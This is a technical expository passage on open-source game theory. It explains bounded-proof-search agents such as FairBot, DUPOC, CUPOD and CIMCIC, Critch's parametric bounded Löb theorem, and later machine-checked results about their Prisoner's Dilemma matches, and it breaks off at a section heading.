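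PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against the □□B agent. The LessWrong user transhumanist atom understander traced this to the DefectBot test: PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but not that the □□B agent does. Against the □□B agent, which nobody can exploit, PrudentBot therefore gets 1 while FairBot gets 2, so Arbital's statement that PrudentBot dominates FairBot is wrong. A PrudentBot that ran its DefectBot test in PA+2 would cooperate here. This fits the advice of LaVictoire and colleagues that a stronger system lets an agent cooperate with more partners without making it less safe.

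### Open problems and assumptions

LaVictoire and colleagues asked whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answered "In a word, no, not yet." They had shown that such cooperation is possible but did not claim that it is practical. They thought governments and corporations might resemble their programs more closely than individual people do, but did not think the results applied straightforwardly to those either.

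They treated unlimited proof search as a convenience. A program could instead search all proofs up to some length N, and they stated that all their theorems would still hold with suitable limits, because logicians already knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. They did not work out the details. Critch (2016) later did so for FairBot in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

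Besides optimality, Barasz and colleagues listed four open problems. One was to find workable methods for agents that reason about all programs at once, such as an agent that cooperates with any opponent it can prove to be both cooperative and unexploitable. Another was to handle games with several good outcomes, where programs like FairBot turn the original game into a bargaining problem without solving it. They also asked what happens when agents use probabilities instead of proofs, and when there are more than two players. For example, three programs that must divide a prize by majority vote, and lose it if no majority agrees, face a harder task than two programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

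The 2014 results rest on six assumptions:

1. Each program receives its opponent's complete and correct source code.
2. Programs can search through all proofs, however long, at no cost.
3. Programs are deterministic, so the same program always makes the same move against the same opponent.
4. The logic is trustworthy. If PA proved something false about an opponent's move, FairBot and PrudentBot could be cooperating with a defector.
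5. There are two players, and each has two moves.
6. A program must above all be unexploitable. Barasz and colleagues then compared programs by which opponents they cooperate with, and did not measure average payoffs in any particular population.

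## Proof search with a length limit: the parametric bounded Löb theorem

Critch called the 2014 agents purely logical entities that no physical computer could run. They can't be run because they search through all proofs, however long. When FairBot plays DefectBot, for example, it searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates. No such proof exists, but there are infinitely many candidates to check, so FairBot never reaches the line of code that makes it defect.

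The natural repair is to limit the length of the proofs. Bounded FairBot, or FairBot(k), checks every text of at most k symbols. It cooperates if one of them proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot(k), and otherwise it defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It always halts, and it is unexploitable at every k as long as its proof system is sound.

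The length limit puts cooperation in doubt. Each of two copies of FairBot(k) cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Both seem bound to reach the limit of k symbols without finding one and defect, as Howard's programs do when they simulate each other for N steps. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and all of them either guessed that the programs defect or gave an invalid argument that they cooperate.

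Barasz and colleagues had expected cooperation, and their announcement on LessWrong credited it to a bounded version of Löb's theorem. In his blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalled that several people had told him the same, but that he had never seen a satisfactory proof. He remarked that some things are hard to write up because they are false. He did find a proof of this result, which he posted as a preprint in February 2016.

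The result appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch 2019). The preprint had used the term "open-source Prisoner's Dilemma", and the article's full title named a whole field, "open-source game theory". The preprint had also argued that causal decision theory was inadequate for programs that read each other, and had compared its simple examples to Thomas Schelling's early work on nuclear deterrence. The article's reference list has no works on causal decision theory or nuclear deterrence. It adds a textbook on provability logic and a 1986 paper by the logician Pavel Pudlák on the length of consistency proofs. The abstract presents the theorem first as a result about verification software and theorem provers, then as one about games.

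### Counting symbols

Critch measured proofs in symbols rather than lines, because even a three-line proof may have a line too long for any computer to store. Let S be the proof system that the programs use. Bounded provability, written □[n] P, means that S has a proof of P with at most n symbols.

S can be PA or an extension of it, with three features: it can represent every computable function, a number k can be written in roughly lg k symbols (lg is the logarithm to base 2), and abbreviations are allowed, so a proof has to spell out a long expression only once. The short notation for numbers matters most. One million takes 20 binary digits and 10¹⁰⁰ takes 333, so a proof can include an enormous search limit while using only a tiny fraction of the length that limit allows.

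The argument uses four properties of bounded provability:

- **Implication distribution.** If P → Q has a proof of a symbols and P has a proof of b symbols, then Q has a proof of a + b + c symbols. The constant c is the same for all P and Q.
- **Quantifier distribution.** If "for every k, φ(k)" has a proof of N symbols, then each single case φ(k) has a proof of C + 2N + lg k symbols, where C is a constant. The longer proof is the old one with a few lines added to fill in k. For fixed N, its length is at most a fixed multiple of lg k.
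- **Bounded necessitation.** If P has a proof of n symbols, then S can prove □[n] P in E(n) symbols.
- **Bounded inner necessitation.** S can prove a corresponding statement about itself, namely □[n] P → □[E(n)] □[n] P.

The proof expansion function E bounds how much longer a proof gets when S has to encode it as a number and verify it step by step. Critch estimated that E(n) would grow in proportion to n in real theorem provers, since known encodings need only proportional space and checking a line mostly means comparing strings. His theorem does not depend on this estimate.

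### One proof for every limit

Löb's theorem becomes false if □ P is replaced by □[n] P for a single fixed limit n, because S can prove □[n] P → P without proving P. For example, let P be a contradiction, ⊥. Then □[n] ⊥ → ⊥ means that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Only finitely many texts are that short, so S can check them all and prove the conditional. But S does not prove ⊥ if it is consistent.

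Critch's theorem avoids this by treating k as a parameter and requiring one proof that covers all its values. For ⊥, such a proof would establish that S has no contradictions of any length, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules it out.

Let p(k) be a formula that makes a claim about each number k. Let f be a computable function that eventually outgrows E(c·lg k), whatever the constant c. The parametric bounded Löb theorem is that there is a number k̂ such that:

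If ⊢ for every k, □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k), then ⊢ for every k > k̂, p(k).

Here ⊢ means "S proves". If E(n) is proportional to n, f only has to grow faster than lg k. The function f(k) = k, which FairBot(k) needs, meets this condition easily.

### The proof

The proof follows the standard proof of Löb's theorem, with a length attached to every box. The hard part is showing that no length exceeds its limit.

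Critch first chose two functions, g and h, such that for large k, g(k) is much larger than lg k, h(k) is much larger than E(g(k)), and f(k) is much larger than h(k). For example, if f(k) = k and E is proportional to its input, g(k) can be k^(1/3) and h(k) can be k^(2/3). When k is one million, lg k is about 20, g(k) is 100, h(k) is 10,000 and f(k) is 1,000,000.

He then needed a formula that refers to its own provability. The classical diagonal lemma supplies self-referring sentences, but only one at a time. Critch's parametric version supplies a formula with k left open, so that a single proof covers every k. Its construction resembles Howard's quine: a formula describes what results from giving a formula its own number, and Critch then gave that formula its own number. The result here is a formula ψ(k) for which S proves

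ψ(k) ↔ (□[g(k)] ψ(k) → p(k)).

So ψ(k) is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". In the steps below, ψ, p, f, g and h stand for their values at k.

The first chain of implications shows what would follow if ψ had a short proof:

1. The proof of the equivalence has a fixed length, because k is a variable in it. By quantifier distribution, S can therefore prove ψ → (□[g] ψ → p) for any particular k in a fixed multiple of lg k symbols.
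2. Suppose that ψ has a proof of g symbols and □[g] ψ has a proof of h symbols. Applying implication distribution twice gives a proof of p with g + h symbols plus a multiple of lg k. For large k this is less than f. In the example it is 10,100 plus a multiple of 20, against a limit of 1,000,000. Hence □[g] ψ → (□[h] □[g] ψ → □[f] p).
3. By the theorem's hypothesis, □[f] p → p. Hence □[g] ψ → (□[h] □[g] ψ → p).

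The second chain removes the extra condition in the middle of line 3:

4. By bounded inner necessitation, □[g] ψ → □[E(g)] □[g] ψ.
5. For large k, E(g) is less than h. Hence □[g] ψ → □[h] □[g] ψ.

Now the two chains meet:

6. From lines 3 and 5, □[g] ψ → p.
7. Line 6 is the right-hand side of the equivalence that defines ψ, so S has proved ψ for every k above some bound. Call the length of this proof N.
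8. Since N is fixed, each single case of ψ has a proof whose length is at most a multiple of lg k. From some number k̂ on, this is less than g. S can establish this too, which gives □[g] ψ for every k > k̂.
9. From lines 6 and 8, p holds for every k > k̂.

### Bounded FairBot against its copy

Let p(k) be "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)", and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, each copy finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. S can derive this implication, □[k] p(k) → p(k), from the code for all k at once. By the theorem, S then proves p(k) for every k > k̂, so for these k both programs cooperate and each player gets 2.

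The proof of cooperation is a fixed text with the value of k filled in, so its length grows only like lg k while the limit grows like k. Raising the limit therefore leaves far more room for the proof. The intuition about endless waiting is wrong because it assumes that the proof has to trace the regress, with a proof about a proof about a proof, until the k symbols run out.

If k is too small for any relevant proof, two copies of FairBot(k) both defect and get 1 each. FairBot(k) even defects against CooperateBot if k is too small for the short proof that CooperateBot cooperates. A limit that is too low therefore prevents the players from cooperating but never lets an opponent exploit them. When k is above the threshold, two copies of FairBot(k) form a program equilibrium, as two unbounded FairBots do.

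### Programs with different code and different limits

Critch's second theorem covers pairs of programs that differ in their code and in their limits.

Different limits create a new problem. Suppose Row's program searches proofs of up to 100 symbols, and Column's has a limit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Column's limit takes 1,001 binary digits to write. Row's program can't fit this number into a proof, so it can't prove anything about the program that contains it. Critch therefore made each program's limit increase with the length of its opponent's code. The revised FairBot(k) searches proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) symbols, where ℓ is that length and G is an increasing function.

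A program A(k) is G-fair if, for every opponent, S proves that A(k) cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols that the opponent cooperates with A(k). The revised FairBot is G-fair, and so is a program that always cooperates. Fairness alone doesn't protect a program from exploitation, because the definition doesn't require the program to defect when there is no such proof.

By the robust cooperation theorem, any two G-fair programs A and B have a threshold r such that A(m) and B(n) cooperate whenever m and n are both above r. The theorem requires E(c·lg k) to grow more slowly than k for every constant c. It also requires G(ℓ) to exceed 6f(2^ℓ) for some function f that grows faster than every E(c·lg k) and more slowly than k. If E is proportional to its input, f(k) can be (lg k)², and G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough. With that G, a program facing an opponent with 1,000 symbols of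 code would extend its proof search 7 million symbols beyond its basic limit.

For the proof, let p(k) be the statement that A(m) and B(n) cooperate for all m and n above k. Suppose that p(k) has a proof of f(k) symbols. Filling in particular values of m and n gives a proof that these two programs cooperate, with a length of 4f(k) + 2 lg m + lg n plus a constant. B(n) can find this proof because its basic limit, n, covers lg n and the constant, and its allowance for the code of A(m) covers the remaining terms. That code contains the number m, so it is longer than lg m, and the allowance for it is more than 6f(m). The same reasoning applies to A(m) with the roles exchanged. Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate, which gives the conditional that the parametric theorem needs. The comparison between f(k) and f(m) works only if f is increasing, a condition that the preprint does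 not list but that is easy to add.

Bounded FairBots written in different programming languages therefore still cooperate once their limits are high enough, but the threshold depends on the pair. No single r works for all G-fair programs, so a programmer can't choose a limit that is sure to be enough for every fair opponent.

### Finite consistency statements

Logicians had studied bounded self-reference long before 2016. They focused on the finite consistency statement Con(n), which says that no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. S can prove Con(n) for any particular n by checking every text of at most n symbols, but that proof is enormous, and logicians wanted to know how much shorter a proof could be. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, credit Harvey Friedman (unpublished, 1979) and Pudlák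 (1986) with showing that any proof of Con(n) in S needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above zero.

This is a bounded counterpart of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, just as Critch's theorem is a bounded counterpart of Löb's. It could not settle whether FairBots cooperate, for two reasons. It concerns only statements about the absence of contradictions, while FairBot needs proofs about what programs do. It also gives a minimum proof length, while cooperation requires a proof short enough for the program to find.

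The consistency results do matter for PrudentBot. Against a FairBot, its DefectBot test requires a proof that the FairBot's search fails, which the 2014 version looked for in PA+1. With length limits, such proofs depend on finite consistency statements. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a program with a length limit can't solve this by using a stronger system and can only raise its limit.

Critch's theorem therefore did not extend the whole theory of modal agents to bounded proof search. In 2021, Barasz and colleagues added a note to their paper saying that bounded analogues of its results had yet to be proved. In 2022, Critch and colleagues were still unsure whether existing logic was adequate for bounded versions of all the modal agents, though they considered the approach highly promising.

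### Stevens's objection

Stevens (July 2016) accepted in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* that Critch's theorem might well be true but doubted that it applied to real programs. His objection concerns models of PA, which are collections of objects that satisfy its axioms. Some models contain the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, together with "non-standard" numbers larger than all of them. No set of first-order axioms can exclude such models.

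A non-standard model can also contain non-standard proofs. Stevens imagined a series of statements in which the first is an axiom and each implies the next. An ordinary proof can reach any statement that is finitely many steps along the series. A non-standard model also contains an object that encodes a "proof" with K steps, where K is a non-standard number. This object satisfies the model's definition of a proof, but seen from outside the model it is infinitely long.

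Stevens argued that the threshold k̂ might likewise be non-standard. In that case, "every k above k̂" would include no ordinary number. Two real FairBots, which can run only for an ordinary number of steps, would never find the proof and would defect.

This problem doesn't affect Critch's theorem, because k̂ is an ordinary number, not an object inside a model. The theorem's "there is a number k̂" is a claim in ordinary mathematics, made outside the proof system, about which statements S proves. The proof obtains k̂ by comparing the lengths of actual finite texts, which are ordinary numbers, with functions like g(k). One such length is the N symbols in line 7. Stevens restated the theorem with all its quantifiers, including the one for k̂, restricted to a model M, which makes it a different theorem.

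FairBot(k) checks finite strings of symbols and does not work inside a model. For any ordinary k above k̂, S has an ordinary, finite proof that the two copies cooperate, and the programs find it. Even if S had proved only that some threshold exists, and nobody had identified the number outside the system, an ordinary threshold would still exist, because S is sound and what it proves is true of the ordinary numbers.

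Duclaux and colleagues make the same distinction between what S can express and what mathematicians prove about S. In their formal version of the theorem, the threshold is an ordinary natural number outside S.

Non-standard models do matter for one premise. In lines 2 and 5 of the proof, S itself must prove that, for all large k, f(k) exceeds the combined lengths and h(k) exceeds E(g(k)). If one of these inequalities were true for every large ordinary number but S could not prove it, some non-standard model would contain an exception, and the argument would fail at that line. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, apparently has this requirement in mind when he asks mathematicians to establish "internal domination" for a specific proof system. With f(k) = k and simple choices of g and h, the requirement should not be a serious obstacle.

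### The unknown threshold

Critch showed that the threshold exists but did not calculate it. One could in principle work it out from the proof, but this would require the exact values of N, C, c and E for a particular system and encoding. Programmers who pick a limit for FairBot(k) therefore can't tell from the theorem whether two copies will cooperate.

In September 2026 Levine listed this as an open problem. The general version is to bound the number of symbols in the shortest proof of P, given a k-symbol proof of Löb's hypothesis, □P → P. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would, in his words, turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". A narrower task is to find an explicit threshold for two copies of FairBot(k). For this, Levine refers to a "repaired cooperation argument", so the original derivation seems to have needed some correction. He also suggested implementing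 a bounded proof search in a weak system, running it on two specific programs, and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

Such experiments would have to stay small, because Critch and colleagues' programs try every string in alphabetical order, and even a two-symbol alphabet has 2^k strings of length k.

### A proved cost for checking proofs

The theorem also did not determine how large the proof expansion function E is. Critch had only estimated that E(n) is proportional to n, and Critch and colleagues explicitly assumed this in 2022. Duclaux and colleagues replaced this assumption with a proved bound when they wrote the theory in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

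They first had to fix a specific system. Theirs is PA with two extra constants, one for cooperation and one for defection, and an axiom that one of these constants is 0 and the other is 1. This let them deal with each of the four assumptions in the earlier work:

| Assumption about the proof system | In the Lean version |
|---|---|
| It can express every computable function | True because the system extends PA |
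| It writes k in about lg k symbols | True because it uses binary numerals |
| It allows abbreviations | Not needed |
| It can verify a proof of n symbols in a number of symbols proportional to n | Replaced by a proved polynomial bound of degree 16 |

The new bound is much weaker than the old assumption. If a proof doubles in length, a bound proportional to its length also doubles, while a bound proportional to the sixteenth power of its length rises 65,536-fold.

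It is still enough, because the argument applies E only to very short proofs. Their length is at most a power of lg k, and raising this to the sixteenth power gives a higher power of lg k, which k eventually outgrows. Critch's condition on f already allowed for this, since it never required E to be proportional to its input. An exponential E could have broken the argument, because 2^(c·lg k) equals k^c, which exceeds the limit k whenever c is greater than 1.

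Duclaux and colleagues first proved the bounded Löb theorem and FairBot's cooperation with itself by assuming bounded inner necessitation. They then proved this assumption, which took about 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines of Lean. Both results now hold for their system without any unproved assumption about the resources needed to check proofs.

The degree does affect how large k may have to be before the guarantee begins. If we ignore all constants, k stays above (lg k)¹⁶ only from about 3 × 10³², and no computer could search all proofs of that length. The allowance for unequal programs also grows with the degree. Under Critch's conditions, an expansion function of degree 16 would permit G(ℓ) = 7ℓ¹⁷, so an opponent with 1,000 symbols of code would need an allowance of 7 × 10⁵¹ symbols instead of 7 million. These figures come from upper bounds, so the real thresholds may be far lower.

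## Transparent institutions: surprising outcomes and their machine-checked proofs

A company can read another company's bylaws before signing a deal, and an agency can publish the procedures it uses to make decisions. Critch and colleagues modelled such institutions as programs that read each other's source code, where the code represents the rules an institution really follows. They used the bounded Löb theorem to work out what several short programs do when they play each other. They found that some programs that cooperate by default defect against each other, and that some that defect by default cooperate.

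Critch and colleagues concluded that game theorists had skipped the step of working out how given programs would play against each other. Tennenholtz and later economists asked which programs players would submit in equilibrium, but players can't choose well between programs unless they can tell how each one would play. Critch and colleagues argued that nobody could yet do this reliably, even for a single match between two five-line programs. They wanted researchers to study these matches whether or not the players are in equilibrium.

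Part of their evidence was how often people wrongly predict what two copies of bounded FairBot will do. In talks to a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, some 95% predicted that both would defect. Critch used the same example in a blog post, *osgt is weird*, where he called for much more research before people build many agents that can read and write code.

The talks show that the result surprises trained people, but anyone who knows the bounded Löb theorem can get the right answer. Better evidence for the claim is that Critch and his co-authors, who knew the theorem well, still could not work out the outcomes of several matches between equally short programs.

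### Four programs

The programs all follow one pattern:

```
given the opponent's code:
    check every text of at most k symbols
    if one of them proves the claim:
        make the first move
    otherwise:
        make the second move
```

They differ in the claim and in the two moves.

| Program | Claim | First move | Second move |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC(k), "defect unless proof of cooperation" | The opponent cooperates with me | Cooperate | Defect |
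| CUPOD(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection" | The opponent defects against me | Defect | Cooperate |
| CIMCIC(k), "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation" | If I cooperate, the opponent cooperates | Cooperate | Defect |
| DIMCID(k), "defect if my cooperation implies defection" | If I cooperate, the opponent defects | Defect | Cooperate |

DUPOC is bounded FairBot, and CUPOD is the same program with cooperation and defection exchanged. Against DefectBot, CUPOD's move depends on its proof-length limit. A limit of 10 symbols is too short for a proof that DefectBot defects, so CUPOD(10) cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion symbols, it finds the proof, defects and gets 1.

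If the proof system is sound, CUPOD never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it, because it defects only after proving that the opponent defects. DUPOC has the opposite guarantee and never cooperates with a defector. CUPOD therefore looks more cooperative, and many readers expected two CUPODs to cooperate more easily than two DUPOCs.

### Why two CUPODs defect

Let p(k) be the statement that CUPOD(k) defects against its own copy. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, each copy finds it and defects, which makes p(k) true. As with bounded FairBot, the bounded Löb theorem then gives a proof of p(k) for every k above some threshold, so both copies defect.

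No matching argument leads to cooperation, because a proof that the other copy cooperates has no effect on CUPOD. It cooperates only when it fails to find a proof that the other copy defects.

If k is too small for the proof of p(k), two CUPODs cooperate and get 2 each. Once k is large enough, they defect and get 1 each, so a greater capacity for reasoning leaves both players worse off. Two DUPOCs benefit from a larger k, because they defect and get 1 each when k is too small but cooperate and get 2 each when it is large enough.

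These results allow programs to act randomly, while the 2014 results required them to be deterministic. Critch and colleagues also considered a program that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. Otherwise it defects. When q is 0.9 and k is large, two copies both cooperate at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random draws are independent. However, one copy will sometimes cooperate while the other defects.

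### From programs to organisations

Critch and colleagues thought organisations might behave in the same way. Two organisations may cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they then open their records to each other, each may conclude that the other is about to defect, and so defect itself. Critch and colleagues suggested that an institution which expects to reveal its inner workings should first move from a policy like CUPOD's to one like DUPOC's.

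For institutions that already have DUPOC-like policies, they drafted a "cooperative affidavit". Representatives of each institution inspect the other's policies, culture and staff, and attach their findings. The signed document then argues as follows:

1. This document and its attachments are a self-evident prediction that both institutions will cooperate.
2. Members of both institutions can read it, so they can tell that the other institution will cooperate.
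3. Each institution's policy is to cooperate once it concludes that the other will.
4. Therefore both will cooperate.

The argument is circular, but the bounded Löb theorem shows that some circular arguments of this kind are valid. The affidavit contains no means of enforcement, so it is not a contract. It works only if the institutions have already adopted the right policies and carried out the inspections.

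The first line is the weak point because the known proofs of Löb's theorem start from a specially built sentence about its own provability, and nothing in them corresponds to a document that simply declares itself to be a proof. Critch and colleagues conjectured that a proof of this more direct form exists, but did not have one. The theorem also applies only to reasoners that can describe their own chains of reasoning and the resources those chains use. An organisation's staff could do this in principle, but their rules are seldom precise enough for anyone to derive a move from them.

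They cited research on teachers' expectations of pupils and on currency crises as real examples of self-fulfilling predictions. They also quoted the economist Paul Krugman, who warned in 1996 that it is very hard to distinguish a crisis that need not have happened from one that reasonable worries about the future made inevitable. It would be similarly hard to show that two agencies fell out because they had learned to read each other.

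In a one-shot game, players reach a Nash equilibrium only if each has some way of knowing what the other will do. Finally, Critch and colleagues argued that whatever provides this knowledge, such as discussion or inspection, could often also let the players reveal binding decision rules, and so do better than the equilibrium. This is plausible for software and for institutions that can visibly change their own rules. It is less plausible for individual people, who can announce a rule but can't easily show that they will follow it.

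### What CIMCIC adds

To cooperate, DUPOC needs a proof that its opponent cooperates, while CIMCIC needs only a proof that its opponent cooperates if CIMCIC does. CIMCIC is still unexploitable. It cooperates only after proving that conditional, so if the proof system is sound, its opponent cooperates too.

Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other when k is large. This may be surprising, since each is ready to cooperate if the other will, but nothing seems to start them off. Suppose there is a proof of at most k/2 symbols that both cooperate. Adding a few symbols turns it into a proof of the conditional that each program looks for, because a conditional is true whenever its second half is. Both programs find this proof and cooperate. The statement "both cooperate" therefore follows from its own short provability, so by the bounded Löb theorem it is true. The same argument shows that CIMCIC and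 DUPOC cooperate with each other.

Without a limit on proof length, CIMCIC would be equivalent to FairBot. Let A be "CIMCIC cooperates" and B "the opponent cooperates", so that A ↔ □(A → B). If PA proves A → B, it also proves □(A → B). From this and CIMCIC's code it proves A, and then B follows from A and A → B. Conversely, if PA proves B, it proves A → B. CIMCIC's condition is therefore equivalent to □B, which is FairBot's condition. The two agents can differ when proofs are limited to k symbols, because k symbols may be enough to prove A → B but not B.

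### Ten open problems

Critch and colleagues listed ten open problems. Three are to find the outcome of a single match: DUPOC against CUPOD (Problem 3), CUPOD against CIMCIC (Problem 5) and DUPOC against DIMCID (Problem 6). Two are to design new programs: a PrudentBot with a length limit (Problem 9) and a program for a game with three moves (Problem 10). Problems 7 and 8 are to develop a version of provability logic that tracks proof lengths, and software that uses it to calculate how large k must be in each match.

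Of the remaining three problems, Problem 1 is the conjecture about a more direct proof of Löb's theorem. Payor's lemma, which Critch presented the following year, also avoids the self-referring sentence, but it is a different theorem. Problem 2 is to determine when a population that contains DUPOCs will evolve until every program rewards cooperation that others can verify. Problem 4 is to write two DUPOCs that find their proofs and cooperate on an ordinary computer.

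The matches are hard because the bounded Löb theorem can show only that a search succeeds. When DUPOC plays CUPOD, at least one search must fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would have found a proof that CUPOD cooperates, but CUPOD would defect because it had found a proof that DUPOC defects. Problem 10 raises a similar difficulty. Its third move, "encroach", is more tempting than defection and more harmful to the opponent. The program should aim for mutual cooperation, then for mutual defection, and encroach only as a last resort. Its search for a proof of mutual defection therefore matters only if its search for a proof of mutual cooperation has failed.

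### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. They noted that symmetry ought to help prove this, because each program is the other with the moves exchanged. But the letters C and D are not exchanged inside the proof checker, so the two programs are not exact mirror images. For example, a proof about cooperation might be slightly shorter than the matching proof about defection.

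In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues removed this difficulty by choosing a proof system in which the two moves are interchangeable. Their system S extends PA with a constant for each move. It does not determine which constant is 0 and which is 1, and it contains the axiom about them in both orders. Exchanging the two constants throughout a proof, which they call transposition, therefore gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols.

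A statement of arithmetic normally refers to a program by its code number, which stays the same when the two constants are exchanged. A statement about DUPOC would therefore still be about DUPOC after the exchange, when it should be about CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues instead refer to each program by an expression that contains the two constants and evaluates to the program's code number. Exchanging the constants then turns the expression for DUPOC into the expression for CUPOD.

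The argument then takes four steps:

1. If one program searches for a proof of some statement, its transpose searches for a proof of the transposed statement, with the same limit. The two searches succeed or fail together. Transposing both programs in a match therefore reverses both moves.
2. Transposing both programs in the match DUPOC against CUPOD gives CUPOD against DUPOC, which is the same match with the players in each other's seats.
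3. DUPOC's move in the new match is therefore the reverse of CUPOD's move in the old one. Since it is the same match, DUPOC's move has not changed. The two programs must make opposite moves.
4. DUPOC can't be the one that cooperates, because it never cooperates with a defector. DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0 for every k. Two CUPODs with a large k are therefore not a program equilibrium, since either player could switch to DUPOC and get 3 instead of 1.

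DUPOC cannot use this argument to prove that CUPOD cooperates, because step 4 relies on the soundness of S, which S cannot prove about itself. The statement "CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC" is true, but S has no proof of it within k symbols, so DUPOC defects.

Duclaux and colleagues claim the result only for S. The original conjecture covered any proof system that meets some general efficiency conditions, and the transposition argument does not apply to a system that treats the two moves even slightly differently. It would be surprising if the outcome depended on such a detail, but nobody has ruled this out.

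### DIMCID always defects

Critch and colleagues designed DIMCID to defect pre-emptively against opponents that would exploit it. In an exercise marked "easy", they gave the outcome of its match with CooperateBot as mutual cooperation and with DefectBot as mutual defection. The CooperateBot answer is wrong, because Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID defects against any given opponent once k is large enough.

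Let p be "DIMCID defects against this opponent" and q "the opponent defects against DIMCID". DIMCID looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent defects", or ¬p → q. This is equivalent to p ∨ q, "at least one of us defects". The proof is short:

1. Suppose p has a proof of at most k/2 symbols.
2. A few more symbols turn it into a proof of p ∨ q. For large k, the whole proof fits within k symbols.
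3. DIMCID finds this proof and defects, which makes p true.
4. S can derive all this from DIMCID's code, so the bounded Löb theorem gives a proof of p for every large k.

The argument makes no use of q, so the opponent's behaviour is irrelevant. DIMCID defects even against CooperateBot.

The trouble arises because a conditional counts as true when its first half is false. DIMCID makes "I cooperate" false by defecting, so its conditional is true whatever the opponent does. CIMCIC avoids this because it cooperates when it finds a proof of its conditional. The first half is then true, so whether the conditional holds depends on the opponent.

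The transpose of CIMCIC, which Duclaux and colleagues call DIMDID, defects if it proves that its own defection implies the opponent's. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, which is the behavior expected of DIMCID in the exercise.

Problem 6 is now easy to answer. DIMCID defects against DUPOC, so no sound system can prove that DIMCID cooperates. DUPOC therefore finds no proof and also defects, and each player gets 1.

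### Proving that a search fails

Other matches remain undecided because they depend on how many symbols it takes to prove that a search fails. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with CupodTrollBot(k), which defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's text is CUPOD(k), and otherwise cooperates. DUPOC is not CUPOD, so CupodTrollBot finds no such proof and cooperates with DUPOC.

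DUPOC cooperates in return only if it can prove this within k symbols. S can easily prove that the two texts differ. But CupodTrollBot's move depends on whether a *proof* exists that they are the same, and S can rule out such a proof only if it can rule out contradictions among its own short proofs. DUPOC therefore has to prove something close to the finite consistency statement Con(k) within about k symbols.

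A proof that a search fails is not always this short. AntiBot(k), for example, searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate, making the proved statement false. AntiBot therefore defects. A proof that its search fails could be extended by a few symbols into a proof that it defects. Since no proof that it defects fits within k symbols, a proof that the search fails must take about k symbols or more.

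Whether S can prove Con(n) in about n symbols appears to be an open question, which Duclaux and colleagues call the bounded consistency problem. Friedman and Pudlák's lower bound of n^ε is compatible with either answer. Even a proof of 2n symbols would be too long. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if DUPOC finds its proof against CupodTrollBot, then S can prove Con(n), for n just below k, in slightly more than k symbols. Showing that the two programs cooperate would therefore also solve the bounded consistency problem.

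If no such short proof exists, DUPOC defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets 0. Yet a program that compared the two texts instead of searching for proofs would treat every opponent as CupodTrollBot does. DUPOC could easily prove that this program cooperates, and would cooperate with it. The 2014 modal agents respond only to their opponents' behaviour, but a program with a limit on proof length may also respond to how hard its opponent's code is to analyse. Critch and colleagues saw this as an advantage because DUPOC rewards opponents for cooperating in a way that others can verify.

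Problem 5, CUPOD against CIMCIC, depends on the same question. If CIMCIC proves its conditional, both programs cooperate. If it doesn't, but CUPOD proves that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If both searches fail, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects. Critch and colleagues had left exactly these three outcomes open. Duclaux and colleagues showed that neither search can succeed unless S has short consistency proofs, but did not determine which outcome occurs.

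### PrudentBot with a length limit

Problem 9 was whether a bounded PrudentBot exists, and Duclaux and colleagues answered it by writing one. Their version runs the original PrudentBot's two proof searches in S, each with a limit of k symbols.

Writing the program was the easy part. The 2014 PrudentBot cooperated with FairBot and with its own copy while taking advantage of CooperateBot. The bounded version also takes advantage of CooperateBot, but its DefectBot test against DUPOC requires a proof that DUPOC's search fails. Its behaviour therefore depends on the bounded consistency problem:

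| Opponent | If S has no short enough proof of failure | If S has one |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | PrudentBot defects, opponent cooperates | The same |
| DefectBot | Both defect | The same |
| DUPOC | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| CIMCIC | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| PrudentBot | Both defect | Both cooperate |

Duclaux and colleagues worked out bounded PrudentBot's moves against 14 programs, including a copy of itself. If S has no short enough proofs of failure, bounded PrudentBot defects against all 14, just as DefectBot would. So Problem 9 has an answer only in the sense that someone can write the program down. We still don't know whether the program does what PrudentBot was meant to do.

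Duclaux and colleagues' program uses the same limit for the DefectBot test and the other search, though a natural variation would give the DefectBot test a much larger limit.

### The Lean proofs

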